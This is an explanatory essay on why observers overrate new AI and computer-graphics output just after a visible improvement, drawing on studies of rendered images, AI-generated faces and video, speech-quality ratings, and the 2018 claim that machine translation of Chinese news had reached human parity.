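# Why observers overrate new AI capabilities right after a salient improvement

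## The claim and how it can be tested

Since the 1980s, people have repeatedly announced that computer graphics, machine translation, synthetic speech or machine-written text is as good as the real thing, and later observers have often found the same output crude. One possible explanation is that a large, visible improvement distorts judgement for a while. Observers see correctly that the new system beats the old one, but underestimate how far it still falls short of a photograph or a competent person.

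Steve Newman, a software engineer, described the experience in August 2025 in *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, a post for his newsletter Second Thoughts. In the 1980s and 1990s he attended SIGGRAPH, an annual computer graphics conference that screened new academic work and Hollywood effects clips. Each year's films added something important, such as shadows or diffuse lighting. Newman remembers marvelling at how real an adventurer looked in flickering torchlight. A year later, after seeing a new algorithm simulate the way hair moves, he laughed at how cartoonish the adventurer's hair had been.

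He thinks people judge AI models in a similar way. Each new model impresses them, and rightly, so they cannot see what it lacks until a better one comes along. His example is a remark by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who told journalists at the launch of GPT-5 that artificial general intelligence would arrive once AI systems could learn continuously. Newman had never heard Altman mention that gap before.

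This anecdote is weak evidence. It relies on one man's memory decades later, and he gives no record of how real he thought the figure looked at the time. "That looks so real" is also ambiguous. It can mean that nobody could tell the picture from film, or only that it looks more real than any earlier computer picture, and a viewer who meant the latter made no mistake. The anecdote is still useful because the clip was the same in both years, while the other clips Newman could compare it with had changed.

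### Comparative and absolute judgement

A comparative judgement ranks two outputs against each other, while an absolute judgement rates how close one output is to a fixed standard, such as a photograph or a human speaker. For example, "this adventurer looks better than last year's figures" is comparative, and "this adventurer could pass for a filmed actor" is absolute.

An observer can correctly judge that a new system is better than the old one and still easily misjudge how good it is. Suppose a computer-made face has ten flaws and a new program removes three of them. A viewer who notices the three repairs knows enough to rank the new face above the old one. To judge how close the new face is to a photograph, the viewer must also know about the seven remaining flaws, and noticing the repairs doesn't help with that.

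People are much better at comparing things than at placing them on a scale. Stewart, Brown and Chater (2005), in *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment*, reviewed half a century of experiments in which people had to name single items from a series, such as tones of different pitch or solutions of different saltiness. People did badly even when they could easily tell any two neighbouring items apart. In two of the pitch experiments, listeners managed the equivalent of naming about five tones without error. Psychologists disagree about which model explains the limit. Tones also vary in only one respect, while a picture or a translation can go wrong in hundreds, so applying these results to photorealism is an extrapolation, though they do make the proposed error plausible.

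Researchers who evaluate machine translation face the same divide. They can ask raters to rank several translations of a sentence or to score each one separately. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020) reports that raters agree with one another more when they rank. But a ranking doesn't show how much better one translation is than another, so a new system may win every comparison with its predecessor and still translate much worse than a good translator.

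A salient improvement is a gain in quality that an observer notices at once because earlier systems plainly lacked it. The hypothesis is that just after such an improvement, observers' comparative judgements are often right, but their absolute judgements are too generous. The timing matters because if people overrate machine output whether or not it has recently improved, they are simply lenient and the improvement explains nothing. The hypothesis does not explain why observers sometimes underrate AI. It also does not imply that the gap between judged and actual quality will last, since the next system may close it.

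### What the measures measure

Human parity is the claim that a system's output is as good as a competent person's. In a Microsoft paper, *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018) gave two definitions. Under the intuitive one, a machine has parity if a bilingual person judges its translation equivalent in quality to a human's. Under the statistical one, which the paper adopted, a machine has parity if there is no statistically significant difference between people's scores for its translations and their scores for human translations. If raters give the machine 69 points out of 100 on average and the translators 70, and a difference of that size could easily arise by chance, the machine has reached parity. Hassan and colleagues cautioned that the machine may still make mistakes, and that a result for one set of test sentences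 and one set of human translations does not necessarily apply to other subjects or languages.

Speech researchers usually use the mean opinion score (MOS), the average of listeners' ratings on a scale from 1 to 5, so ratings of 5, 4, 4 and 3 give a score of 4.0. The procedure comes from telephone engineering, and researchers still cite the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) standard *Methods for subjective determination of transmission quality* (1996) as its source. The term became so widely used that the ITU later issued *Mean opinion score (MOS) terminology* (2016), partly to help readers tell whether a score came from listeners or from a computer model that predicts their ratings.

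A mean opinion score (MOS) depends partly on the test that produced it, even though it looks like a rating on a fixed scale. In *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech* (2025), Cooper, Le Maguer and colleagues warn that comparing scores from separate listening tests is not meaningful, because the context of each test biases the ratings. Two voices that each scored 4.2 in different years' tests may differ greatly in quality.

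In a forced-choice test, a judge must say which of two items is the human or real one, so guessing gives the right answer 50% of the time. For *GANalyze* (2019), crowd workers saw a real photograph paired with an image from a generative adversarial network, an early kind of neural image generator, and had to say which was which. The method goes back to the psychologist Gustav Fechner in the 1860s. It is attractive because judges who compare two items don't have to apply a rating scale consistently, as Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026) explain in *TRIG*. Some researchers, including Xu and colleagues, also let judges declare a tie. This produces more faithful answers when the items really are indistinguishable, but a tie gives little information about which item is better.

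Forced choice also gives the judge a standard when one of the two items is human-made or real. The judge can then assess how close the machine has come by comparing the two items, which people do well.

The fooling rate is the share of trials in which judges take a machine's output for a human's or for a real recording. In a forced choice between real and generated items, a perfect imitation should score about 50%, and a higher rate means that judges find the fakes more convincing than the real items. The rate depends on the test conditions as well as the machine. *Image Super-Resolution via Iterative Refinement* (2021), a paper about turning small, coarse pictures into detailed ones, reports separate rates for a task in which judges also saw the coarse original and one in which they did not.

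An artefact is a flaw in an output that reveals that a machine made it, such as a guitar whose strings hang slack. *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues, 2025), the source of that example, sorts the flaws in AI images of people into five groups: errors of anatomy, such as an overlong neck; physical impossibilities, such as shadows that fall in different directions; a waxy look to the skin; objects that could not work; and scenes that no society would produce. The paper measures how photorealistic an image is by how often people fail to tell that it is artificial. Asking viewers whether an image looks photorealistic would instead collect their opinions.

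### Two kinds of evidence

The most direct test is to have people judge the same output again years later. Cooper and Yamagishi did this in *How do Voices from Past Speech Synthesis Challenges Compare Today?* (2021), mainly with artificial voices from research competitions held between 2008 and 2020. They took 38 samples from each of 187 sources, some of them human speakers, and had 304 new listeners rate them from 1 to 5. The recordings were the same except for some standardizing of format and volume, so any change in the ratings has to come mainly from the listeners or from the test.

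A later drop in a voice's score can easily come from the test itself. Raters tend to use the whole scale whatever the quality of the items, which researchers call range-equalising bias. A voice that earned a 4 as the best of its year might earn a 3 beside better voices, even if the new listeners hear nothing in it that the first ones missed. *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech* (2023) shows how to look for this bias. New listeners rated the same sources in smaller and better sets, down to a set of only the top 11, five of which were recordings of real people. If a voice's score changes between these sets within the same study, the passage of time cannot be the reason.

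A lower score for an old system therefore proves little by itself. It is more informative when both tests include natural speech and the gap between the machine and the human speaker has widened, though the gap can also widen when the mix of items changes. The result may also depend on who the new judges are. Cooper and Yamagishi's judges were native speakers of Japanese listening to English, because of the study's location. Repeating a forced-choice test would give a clearer comparison, because the score expected from guessing is always 50%.

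The other check is to have stricter judges evaluate the output at the time of the claim, or to evaluate it then under stricter conditions. Läubli and colleagues identified three ways a translation test can unduly favor machine translation. The raters may not be professional translators. They may see single sentences without the rest of the article, which human translators work with but most translation systems of the period did not. And the human translations used for comparison may be poor. For images, researchers can vary the viewing time. Kamali and colleagues randomly assigned viewers to look for one, five, ten or twenty seconds, or for as long as they liked.

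This kind of evidence avoids the problems of drifting scales and changing tastes, but it doesn't show why ordinary raters missed errors that experts found. The improvement may have dazzled the raters, or they may never have had a fair chance of seeing the errors and would have missed them in any year. A test can also be too strict. Viewers looking for fakes will reject some genuine photographs, so the researcher needs real items in the test and a human baseline, which is measured human performance to compare with the system's score.

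The strongest evidence would be a case in which disinterested judges passed an output in a sound test when it was new, and later judges failed the same output in the same test. Evidence that falls short of this leaves room for other explanations.

### Rival explanations

The simplest alternative explanation is that sellers exaggerate. A company that announces human parity often has a product to promote, and Hassan and colleagues conceded that earlier announcements of this kind had been too optimistic. If exaggeration fully explains the overrating, judges who have nothing to gain and don't know which output came from the machine should not make the same error. Both explanations can be true at once, since a developer who has spent years on a system's worst flaw may be the person most sincerely impressed when it disappears.

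Hand-picked samples could also explain the overrating. Someone who sees only a system's best work can judge that work correctly but still overrate the system. Kamali and colleagues chose the 450 AI images for their main experiment from more than 3,000 they had generated, then ran a second phase with 482 images that nobody had selected, to measure the effect of selection. The SIGGRAPH film show was also a selection, presumably of the year's best work. But selection cannot explain Newman's change of mind, because he laughed at the same figure that had earlier impressed him.

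The statistical definition also makes parity easier to reach in a small or noisy study. Suppose judges can spot the machine's output 60% of the time. In a test of 50 trials, they will typically get about 30 right. Guessers do at least that well roughly one time in ten, so the researcher finds no significant difference. In 1,000 trials, the same judges would get about 600 right, which guessers would practically never do. Cooper and colleagues tell reviewers to be cautious when a paper calls two systems equivalent because a test found no significant difference, and to check that the test was rigorous enough to have found one. They add that pairwise comparisons can reveal finer differences than a MOS test, and that difficult test sentences can also help. If the original test was weak, the mistake may lie in the statistics rather than in anyone's perception.

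Hindsight is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. People retell the claims that proved wrong because they make good stories, but rarely mention correct claims that a machine had matched people, because those are now ordinary facts. A collection of well-known mistakes will therefore seem to show that observers always overrate new machines, however often they were right. Testing for this requires following all the claims people made in a given period, including those that held up. Newman's recollection is open to the same doubt, since he remembers the clips he later laughed at and may have forgotten others that looked just as good a year later.

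## Images called photorealistic, from computer graphics to AI photographs

Old reviews are a better record than memory of how computer graphics looked when they were new, because critics wrote them before better graphics existed. *Final Fantasy: The Spirits Within*, a science-fiction film that opened in July 2001, is a useful case because its entire human cast was computer-generated. In *Final Fantasy*, a note on his website about seeing the film that month, Sauve calls it the first full-length computer-animated film to attempt complete photorealism.

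### What critics said of the first digital actors

The grandest claims seem to have come from marketing. In *Final Fantasy*, a review that gives the film a C, Vaux complains that the advance hype had presented it as an earth-shattering moment in the history of cinema. Critics were more careful. The Los Angeles Times' *‘Final Fantasy’ Sticks to Game Plan* (11 July 2001) calls the characters "photorealistic human beings", but a few lines later its critic jokes that anyone who finds them indistinguishable from real people has had too much to drink. "Photorealistic" evidently described the look the animators wanted and didn't mean that the figures had fooled anyone.

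Other reviewers hedged similarly. Sauve wrote that the figures came close to living actors but were still plainly different. He thought this closeness made them harder to watch, and that a slightly more stylized film would have won endless praise. Christianity Today's *Artificial Creation* describes the digital actors as "nearly lifelike" and their skin as "almost human".

The detail impressed people. The Los Angeles Times critic remarked on how much had appeared in print about the heroine's 60,000 hairs. Lisa Alspector of the Chicago Reader, in a review of *Final Fantasy* excerpted on Rotten Tomatoes, never stopped marvelling at the heroine's pores and strands of hair. *Assembling Reality* (Manovich, 1992), an essay on realism in computer graphics, had listed hair, cloth, leather and the jump of a frog among the things that animators could not yet do. They could already manage the shape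 of a face, plastic, metal and a bird in flight. Convincing hair was therefore a salient improvement nine years later, which is why critics paid it so much attention. They also noticed what was still missing. The Los Angeles Times critic compared the love scenes to watching two expensive mannequins kiss in a shop window.

Fourteen years later, a review on the film criticism site Alternate Ending (2015) called the film's ugliness pervasive and the biggest single reason it is bad, though it allowed that parts are beautifully designed. This verdict is much harsher, but it doesn't show that the first critics were wrong about how real the figures looked. They had never mistaken the figures for people, and ugliness is a different complaint from a lack of realism. The film is therefore a poor example of observers overrating a new capability. However, a handful of professional reviews are weak evidence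 of how ordinary audiences reacted, and some viewers may have been more easily convinced.

Statements by the makers of graphics software need careful reading too, because people can retell a goal as a claim. Manovich quotes three well-known graphics scientists who wrote in 1987 that by "high quality" they meant pictures virtually indistinguishable from live-action film. They were describing their goal for the software. An *American Scientist* article with examples from 2007 and 2008 still placed perfectly convincing game graphics in the future. Pixar's computers took about 23,000 seconds, more than six hours, to render an average frame of *Ratatouille*, while a game has to render 60 frames every second.

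Manovich also discusses an idea from the film theorist Jean-Louis Comolli that is close to what Newman remembers from SIGGRAPH. Comolli thought that each new technique, such as sound or color, makes viewers see how unrealistic earlier films were, but also reminds them that something better will replace the present image. The critics of 2001 sound more like Comolli's wary viewers than like people who believed the gap had closed. Animation companies gave them plenty of encouragement to look at the improvements, designing films to show off the newest algorithm and dropping older effects once every competitor had them.

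### A computed box that passed for a real one

Fifteen years before *Final Fantasy*, a much simpler computer image did well in a proper test. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Computer Graphics Imagery*, Meyer, Rushmeier and colleagues (1986) compared a real box with a computed picture of it. At Cornell University they built a cube with one open side, painted the inside with flat house paint and lit it through milky glass in the ceiling. For the visual test, the left wall was red, the right wall blue and the others white, and two small blocks stood on the floor.

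They computed the picture with the radiosity method, which came from research on how heat spreads inside an enclosure. The program divides the walls and blocks into small patches and works out how much light leaves each one:

*Bᵢ = Eᵢ + ρᵢ Σⱼ Fᵢⱼ Bⱼ*

Here *Bᵢ* is the light leaving patch *i*, and *Eᵢ* is the light the patch emits, which is zero unless it belongs to the lamp. *ρᵢ* is the share of incoming light that the patch reflects, and *Fᵢⱼ* depends only on the shapes and positions of patches *i* and *j*. Since the brightness of every patch depends on all the others, the program solves the equations together. This captures effects that earlier methods missed, such as a red wall tinting the white one beside it. But the method assumes that every surface is perfectly matte, meaning that it scatters light evenly in all directions.

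The team first measured the light at 25 points across the open side of an empty white cube. The predictions were typically off by less than 4% once the calculation allowed for the lamp shining more strongly downward than sideways.

They then had 20 volunteers, ten of them from Cornell's computer graphics laboratory, sit in the dark facing the glass backs of two large cameras. One camera pointed at the box and the other at a television showing the computed picture, and a curtain hid both from the volunteers. Nine of the 20 chose the wrong camera when asked which one showed the real box, about what guessing would produce.

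That result is less decisive than it sounds, because each person made only one choice, and even judges who can pick correctly 70% of the time will get 11 or fewer right out of 20 about one time in nine. The volunteers also noticed real differences between the images. Many commented on the computed picture's fuzzy shadows and brighter ceiling corners. The corners were in fact brighter, because for this picture the program had assumed a lamp that shines evenly. People could apparently see that the two images differed without knowing which differences identified the computed one.

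The viewing conditions also favored the computer image. The cameras showed the scene upside down on ground glass, which made small flaws in both images less obvious. The television could not show the lamp convincingly, so the team hid the lamp behind a flap. Meyer and colleagues reported all of this and called their work a first step. Barbour and Meyer (1992) also qualified the result, describing the comparison as successful "under restricted viewing conditions". In a student thesis, *An evaluation of the quality of contemporary ray tracing methods*, Meier (2009) considers the matte surfaces the experiment's greatest flaw because such materials are rare in real scenes.

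The test used a still picture of a matte box, so it did not cover hair, skin or movement, such as how a face changes when someone speaks. Skin scatters light beneath its surface, and hair consists of thousands of thin, shiny strands that cast shadows on one another. An equation for matte patches describes neither. Manovich explains that recreating any object means solving three separate problems: its shape, its effect on light and its pattern of movement. Exact solutions were mathematically out of reach, so researchers worked on particular cases one at a time, often those that the Pentagon or Hollywood would pay for. Success with one material did not mean that they could reproduce the next. Someone who saw the box in 1986 could truthfully say that a computer had matched reality in that case, but would have been badly wrong to say so of almost any other scene.

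### Portraits from rendering software

By the 2010s artists could render faces on computers so realistically that it was a legal problem to decide whether an image was a photograph. American courts usually leave that decision to jurors, and Holmes, Banks and Farid (2016), in *Assessing and Improving the Identification of Computer-Generated Portraits*, tested how well ordinary people can make it. They matched each of 30 high-quality computer-generated portraits, most of them made since 2014, with a photograph of a similar person in a similar pose, and 250 online workers judged the 60 pictures one at a time.

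The percentage of correct answers can mislead in such a test, because a viewer who calls everything a photograph gets every photograph right. Holmes and colleagues therefore calculated a measure of sensitivity called *d′* ("d-prime"):

*d′ = z(H) − z(F)*

*H* is the share of computer-generated portraits that viewers correctly call computer-generated, and *F* is the share of photographs they wrongly call computer-generated. The function *z* converts each share into a position on a bell curve. A *d′* of 0 means viewers can't tell the two kinds of image apart.

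The average was 1.64, down from 2.46 in an earlier experiment by Farid and a colleague that used images rendered before 2010. For a viewer with no bias toward either answer, those values correspond to about 79% and 89% correct. Rendering had clearly improved, but viewers could still usually tell the portraits from photographs. About one viewer in eight scored above the earlier average.

When unsure, viewers also tended to answer "photograph". On a scale where 1 means no leaning and higher numbers mean a leaning toward "photograph", they scored about 2.5 for the newer images and about 2.4 for the older, cruder ones. The hypothesis predicts overrating of the newer images, but the improvement doesn't explain this leaning, since it was nearly as strong for the older ones. When Holmes and colleagues showed a new group 20 labelled examples beforehand, the leaning fell to about 1.5, while *d′* rose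 only slightly, to 1.73.

The pictures showed one person from the neck up. Holmes and colleagues expected a full figure interacting with other people to be much harder to render and easier to identify as computer-generated, and later work on AI images partly supports this.

### AI faces that looked more real than photographs

Generative adversarial networks can produce faces without an artist. One network generates the faces, a second learns to distinguish them from photographs, and the first uses the second's feedback to improve. Sophie Nightingale and Hany Farid published a prominent test of such faces in 2022. As the Content Authenticity Initiative's *How realistic are AI-generated faces?* describes it, 315 paid participants saw 128 faces one at a time, half of them real and half generated by StyleGAN2. They classified 48.2% correctly. In Nightingale and Farid's second experiment, training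 raised accuracy to 59%, according to *What you see is not what you get anymore* (Högemann, Betke and Thomas, 2025).

A score near 50% suggests that people were guessing. But in *AI Hyperrealism*, Miller, Steward and colleagues (2023) reanalyzed the data and found that participants called 69.5% of the White AI faces human, and only 52.2% of the White human faces. For faces of other races, both figures were close to 50%. Miller and colleagues then showed the White faces to 124 new participants, all White Americans, who called 66% of the AI faces and 51% of the real ones human. The three faces that people most often took for human were all artificial.

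These participants noticed a difference between the two kinds of face but misinterpreted it, since viewers who saw no difference would have called both kinds human equally often. Miller and colleagues attribute the mistake to how average the AI faces look. About 69% of the faces in StyleGAN2's training data were White, and such programs tend to exaggerate whatever is most common in their data. The resulting faces seemed familiar and well proportioned, and people took those qualities as signs of a real person. A machine-learning program used the same cues to sort the faces accurately. A later study, which PsyPost covered, also found that AI faces were closer to the mathematical average than real ones.

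Confidence made matters worse. The participants who made the most errors on AI faces were also the surest of their answers.

Here people with no stake in the result overrated a machine's output in a controlled test, which the film reviews could not show. But there is little sign that excitement about a recent improvement caused the error, and it persisted as people got used to AI images. *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025) used faces from StyleGAN3, a successor released in 2021. ScienceAlert reports that untrained people of ordinary ability identified only 31% of the AI faces as AI-generated, while untrained super-recognizers, who are exceptionally good at recognizing faces, identified 41%. Other participants from each group first had a short lesson in spotting flaws such as badly drawn hair or a missing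 tooth. Those of ordinary ability then identified 51%, and the super-recognizers 64%.

Claims in 2022 that people could not pick out AI faces were right and have held up, but they applied to close-ups that someone had already checked for obvious flaws. Miller and colleagues point out that both scientists and people who post such faces online do this screening.

### Groups, longer looks and rejected pictures

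Kamali and colleagues tested a much wider range of pictures in 2024, from portraits to groups of people in unposed moments. The images came from Midjourney, Firefly and Stable Diffusion, which use a newer technique called diffusion to refine random noise step by step into a picture. Viewers correctly identified 76% of the AI images and 74% of the photographs. The analysis leaves out 68 AI images that more than nine in ten viewers had caught, so the generators look somewhat better in these figures than they were.

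Viewers recognized AI-generated portraits least often, 72.7% of the time, compared with 73.4% for candid groups, 76.2% for posed groups and 77.2% for full-length figures, so accuracy did not rise steadily with the complexity of the scene. The difference was larger among the hardest tenth of all images, which included 16% of the portraits but only 3% of the posed groups. A portrait typically has a blurred background and a simple pose, which leaves fewer places for mistakes. Selection may have narrowed the differences between the averages, since the researchers kept only their best attempts and had particular trouble getting clean images that were not portraits.

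Viewing time made a bigger difference. Viewers recognized 72% of the AI images after one second, 77% after five seconds and 82% after 20 seconds. They did worse than guessing on 43% of the AI images when they had one second to look, and on 17% when they had 20 seconds. The recognition rate for one picture rose from 27% to 70%. Someone who scrolls past an image and says it looks perfectly real may be accurately describing how it looks in the first second.

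Viewers also seem to have concentrated on hands and faces and often missed objects that could not work as shown, such as a tennis racket with slack strings. Of the comments explaining viewers' suspicions, 61% mentioned problems with anatomy and only 21% mentioned such objects. When the researchers examined the harder images, they found such objects in 59% and anatomical errors in 51%. The comparison is rough, because a language model sorted the comments and the two sets of images were not the same. A longer look helped viewers most with errors involving such objects.

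Selection had an even larger effect for the best pictures. Kamali and colleagues reran the prompts for 39 of their chosen images at least 11 times each and kept every result. The chosen image was harder to recognize as AI-generated than 84% of the new ones. Where viewers had recognized the chosen image only 30% to 50% of the time, the recognition rate for new images from the same prompt was 31 percentage points higher on average. Where they had recognized it more than 80% of the time, the increase was only 4 points. An astonishing AI photograph on social media therefore shows what a generator can occasionally produce, but is much weaker evidence of its usual output.

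### How the comparison changes the answer

People's judgements of the same pictures can change with what they see alongside them. Gauthier (2026) reports two studies in *Hyperrealism in AI face detection is context-dependent*, a conference abstract from Vanderbilt University. In both, she paired real faces from poor-quality webcam photographs with faces that ChatGPT-4o had generated in a similar style. The faces in each pair differed in race and gender in the first study, which had 68 participants. In the second, with 101 participants, she used the same faces but matched the pairs by race and gender.

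Most people in both studies mistook the AI faces for the real ones, and the error was significantly more common in the second. Gauthier's explanation is that when race and gender no longer differed, the AI face's slightly more polished look stood out, and people treated polish as a sign that a face was real. The effect was not limited to White faces, so an excess of White faces in the training data cannot fully explain it. Different people took part in the two studies, which leaves some doubt, but the faces themselves cannot explain the increase in errors.

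Most participants were very sensitive to the difference between the two kinds of face but attached the wrong label to it, as some of the Cornell volunteers may have done with the fuzzy shadows. People who scored well on a general test of object recognition were more likely to get the label right.

This weakens the case for using forced choice to hold the standard constant. The real photograph in a pair can serve as the standard only if viewers know what real photographs look like under those conditions, and many apparently expect them to look better than a bad webcam's images. A fooling rate above 50% may therefore reflect the quality of the photographs as much as that of the AI images.

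### What people could still detect in 2026

*Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May* (2026) summarizes earlier experiments as showing that detection accuracy often approaches chance as generators improve. The newest results confirm this for some kinds of image and contradict it for others.

AI-generated still images do seem to have become harder to recognize in general. In *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, an analysis for the research institute Epoch AI, Das finds that US adults recognize about 71% of images from early Midjourney models but only 54% of those from models released since 2025. In April 2025, Högemann and colleagues found large differences between generators for images of landscapes, buildings and interiors. Their 104 participants recognized 63.7% of the AI images overall, but only 29% of those from FLUX.1-dev. The study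 used just five hand-picked images per model, so a few unusually convincing ones could account for much of the 29% result.

A week after OpenAI unveiled its video generator Sora, the design company iA published an essay reminding readers how much the first DALL-E and Midjourney pictures had impressed them about a year earlier. By the time of the essay, in February 2024, iA argued that most people could recognize careless AI images at a glance and that the pictures had become a cliché. This is the pattern the hypothesis describes, and iA recorded it at the time. But if people still miss almost three in ten early Midjourney images, as Das's figure indicates, they have not learned to recognize them as thoroughly as iA implied. People remember the AI images they caught and never find out about the ones they missed. There is also no matching test from 2022 to show whether viewers did worse when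 the images were new.

The essay predicted that AI video would also become easier to recognize. The Sora clips gave some support for this. A young woman walking through Tokyo seemed to age by decades, horses faded out of a Gold Rush scene, and three puppies became a heap of puppies. Those clips may well look crude now, but newer video has become harder to recognize, at least in part.

In *Synthetic Realities* (2026), 87 participants judged 18 real clips and 18 AI clips, six from each of three techniques. They correctly identified 79% of the clips made by animating a still image, 49% of those made by extending real footage beyond the edges of the frame, 43% of those made from a written description alone, and 64% of the real clips. In *Reality Perception Gap* (2026), 225 people, mostly undergraduates, labelled 22 clips and correctly identified 44.5% of the AI-manipulated ones.

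Scores below 50% do not indicate hyperrealism here, because these viewers also called about a third of the real clips artificial. The useful comparison is between how often they said "AI" about AI clips and about real ones. If the two rates are equal, people cannot tell the difference.

Two more studies belong in that comparison. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026), three reviewers judged each of nearly 18,000 videos and could answer "uncertain". *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) describes a large web experiment that began in August 2025 with portraits from ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3, and *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) gives the detection rates.

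| Kind of image | Source | AI items called AI | Real items called AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video from a written description | *Synthetic Realities* | 43% | 36% |
| Real video manipulated with AI | *Reality Perception Gap* | 44.5% | 33% |
| Video extended beyond the frame | *Synthetic Realities* | 49% | 36% |
| Video of crisis events | *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* | 60% | at most 28% |
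| Video from a still image | *Synthetic Realities* | 79% | 36% |
| Portraits from ChatGPT-4o | *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* | 80% | 14% |
| Portraits from Imagen 3 | *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* | 89% | 14% |

Surprisingly, people recognized these 2025 portraits as AI-generated far more often than they recognize faces from the much older StyleGAN programs. They also did well with ChatGPT-4o, whose faces fooled most of Gauthier's participants. Much of that difference is probably because Gauthier asked for a webcam look and compared the results with bad photographs. Exposure may matter too, since *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* treats detection as an ability that changes as people see AI pictures in daily life and adapt to them. Whether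 AI portraits are indistinguishable from photographs depends on the generator, the style and the photographs used for comparison.

The viewer's skill also matters. An expert told CBS News' *Can you spot an AI image?* (2026) that the old giveaways, such as distorted fingers and unnatural eyes, have largely disappeared, but training can still improve people's judgment. Macdonald (2026), in *Six features can help you spot AI-generated faces*, reports that training in the right visual cues nearly doubled accuracy on AI faces. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), a 30-minute lesson with 57 example images helped US government analysts judge both real and AI pictures, although the analysts took it in 2024, when generators made more of the familiar mistakes.

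The claim that untrained viewers cannot tell generated images from real ones is now true, or very nearly true, for three kinds of image: close-up StyleGAN faces that someone has checked for flaws, typical still images from models released since 2025, and short videos that the best generators make from a written description. The evidence is thinnest for video, since the 43% comes from six clips. The claim is false for videos animated from a still image, and it was false for ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3 portraits in the large web experiment. The most detailed data on images of groups and full-length people are still those of Kamali and colleagues from 2024. Viewers could usually identify the generated images then, especially if they took their time, but better generators have since replaced the ones tested.

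## The 2018 claim that machine translation had reached human parity

Claims about translation are easier to check than claims about images, because translation researchers often publish their systems' output along with the ratings. In March 2018 Hassan and colleagues announced that Microsoft's latest system translated Chinese news into English as well as professional translators did. They released their data, and by the end of the year two other groups had shown the same translations to new judges.

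Such announcements go back to the start of the field. In January 1954 IBM and Georgetown University showed reporters a computer that translated about 60 Russian sentences into English, using six grammar rules and a 250-word vocabulary. Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown team, predicted that machines might translate texts in several important fields within three to five years. In 2016 Google's researchers subtitled a paper on their neural system "Bridging the Gap between Human and Machine Translation". They wrote that it approached the accuracy of average bilingual translators on some test sets. That claim appears at the start of *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (Läubli, Sennrich and Volk, 2018), one of the two re-examinations of Microsoft's result.

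### What Microsoft's raters saw

The test sentences came from the 2017 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which runs a yearly competition between translation systems. Microsoft's best entry combined nine neural networks. Each network produced eight English versions of a sentence, and another program scored all 72 and picked one.

The raters were bilingual crowd workers, 15 in each round. They saw one Chinese sentence and one English translation at a time, without the rest of the article, and used a slider to rate, from 0 to 100, how accurately the English conveyed the meaning. They did not know where a translation came from. Some translations were deliberately damaged to catch workers who were not paying attention.

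| Translation | Average score |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's new system | 69.0 |
| New professional translation | 68.5 |
| Google Translate output corrected by people | 67.3 |
| Best system of the 2017 competition | 62.3 |
| WMT's original human translation | 62.1 |
| Microsoft's public translation service | 56.0 |
| Google's public translation service | 54.1 |

The half-point difference between the top two was not significant, so the system met the team's definition of parity. Raters also scored the new system almost seven points above the previous year's winner and 13 or more above the public services. Nobody has overturned the finding that it was a very large improvement on those systems.

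The same table shows how much parity depends on the human translation used for comparison. WMT's original translation contained known errors, and the raters scored it level with the competition's 2017 winner, so by the same definition a machine had already matched a human translation a year earlier. Hassan and colleagues noticed that this translation was poor and paid for a new one, which made the test harder for their own system.

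The paper's headline figures come from one sample of sentences, which nearly the same group of workers rated three times. On three other samples, the professional translation scored higher than the system, by 0.7, 2.1 and 1.4 points. None of these differences was statistically significant by itself, but that does not prove the translations were equally good. The team decided against pooling the samples because that might have distorted the way it standardized the scores.

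Hassan and colleagues limited their claim to Chinese-to-English news and counted the remaining errors. In 500 of the system's sentences, they found wrong words in 7.6%, bad grammar in 6.3% and missing words in 5.5%. But in the abstract they wrote simply that the quality "is at human parity when compared to professional human translations", without explaining that parity meant no statistically significant difference. Microsoft called the result a historic milestone in its announcement. It mentioned Chinese-to-English news in the headline but not the statistical definition, so readers would naturally have taken the claim to mean that the machine and human translations were equally good.

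### Whole articles instead of single sentences

Läubli, Sennrich and Volk suspected that raters had missed the difference because they judged sentences one at a time. They showed the system's output and the professional translation from Microsoft's data side by side to professional translators with an average of almost 14 years' experience. One group also saw the Chinese and chose the version that better expressed its meaning, while another saw only the English and chose the better text. Each translator judged some single sentences in random order and some complete articles, which averaged about eight sentences.

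| Question | Unit | Preferred machine | No preference | Preferred human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which is closer in meaning? | Sentence | 49.5% | 9.1% | 41.4% |
| Which is closer in meaning? | Article | 37.0% | 11.0% | 52.0% |
| Which is better English? | Sentence | 31.7% | 17.3% | 51.0% |
| Which is better English? | Article | 22.0% | 28.5% | 49.5% |

Microsoft's result held up even with professional judges, as long as they judged meaning one sentence at a time. They slightly preferred the machine translation, but the difference was not statistically significant. When they judged whole articles, they significantly preferred the human translation.

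Judges also clearly preferred the human translation for the quality of its English, even in single sentences. Microsoft had asked its raters only about meaning, so its test could not have detected this preference. The result surprised Läubli, Sennrich and Volk, because fluent English was supposed to be the strong point of neural systems. They suggest that most of the judges who saw the Chinese text were native Chinese speakers and may have been more lenient toward the machine's more literal wording.

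The sentence results are less reliable than the article results. They come from only two translators per question, because the team discarded the other sentence ratings after finding that some sentences came from articles the same translators had judged.

Some translation errors are hard to notice in a single sentence. One of the news articles reports on a Hong Kong festival that the professional translator calls the "2016 Ullam Cultural Festival" in both of the first two sentences. Microsoft's system calls it the "2016 Ullambana Cultural Festival" in the first sentence and the "2016 Python Cultural Festival" in the second. Someone who reads only the second sentence in English has no particular reason to suspect an error, but anyone who has just read the first will notice that the name changed. The system translated each sentence separately, so it could not keep the name consistent. In a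 six-sentence article about an app called "WeChat Move the Car", it gave the app three different names, including "Twitter Move Car".

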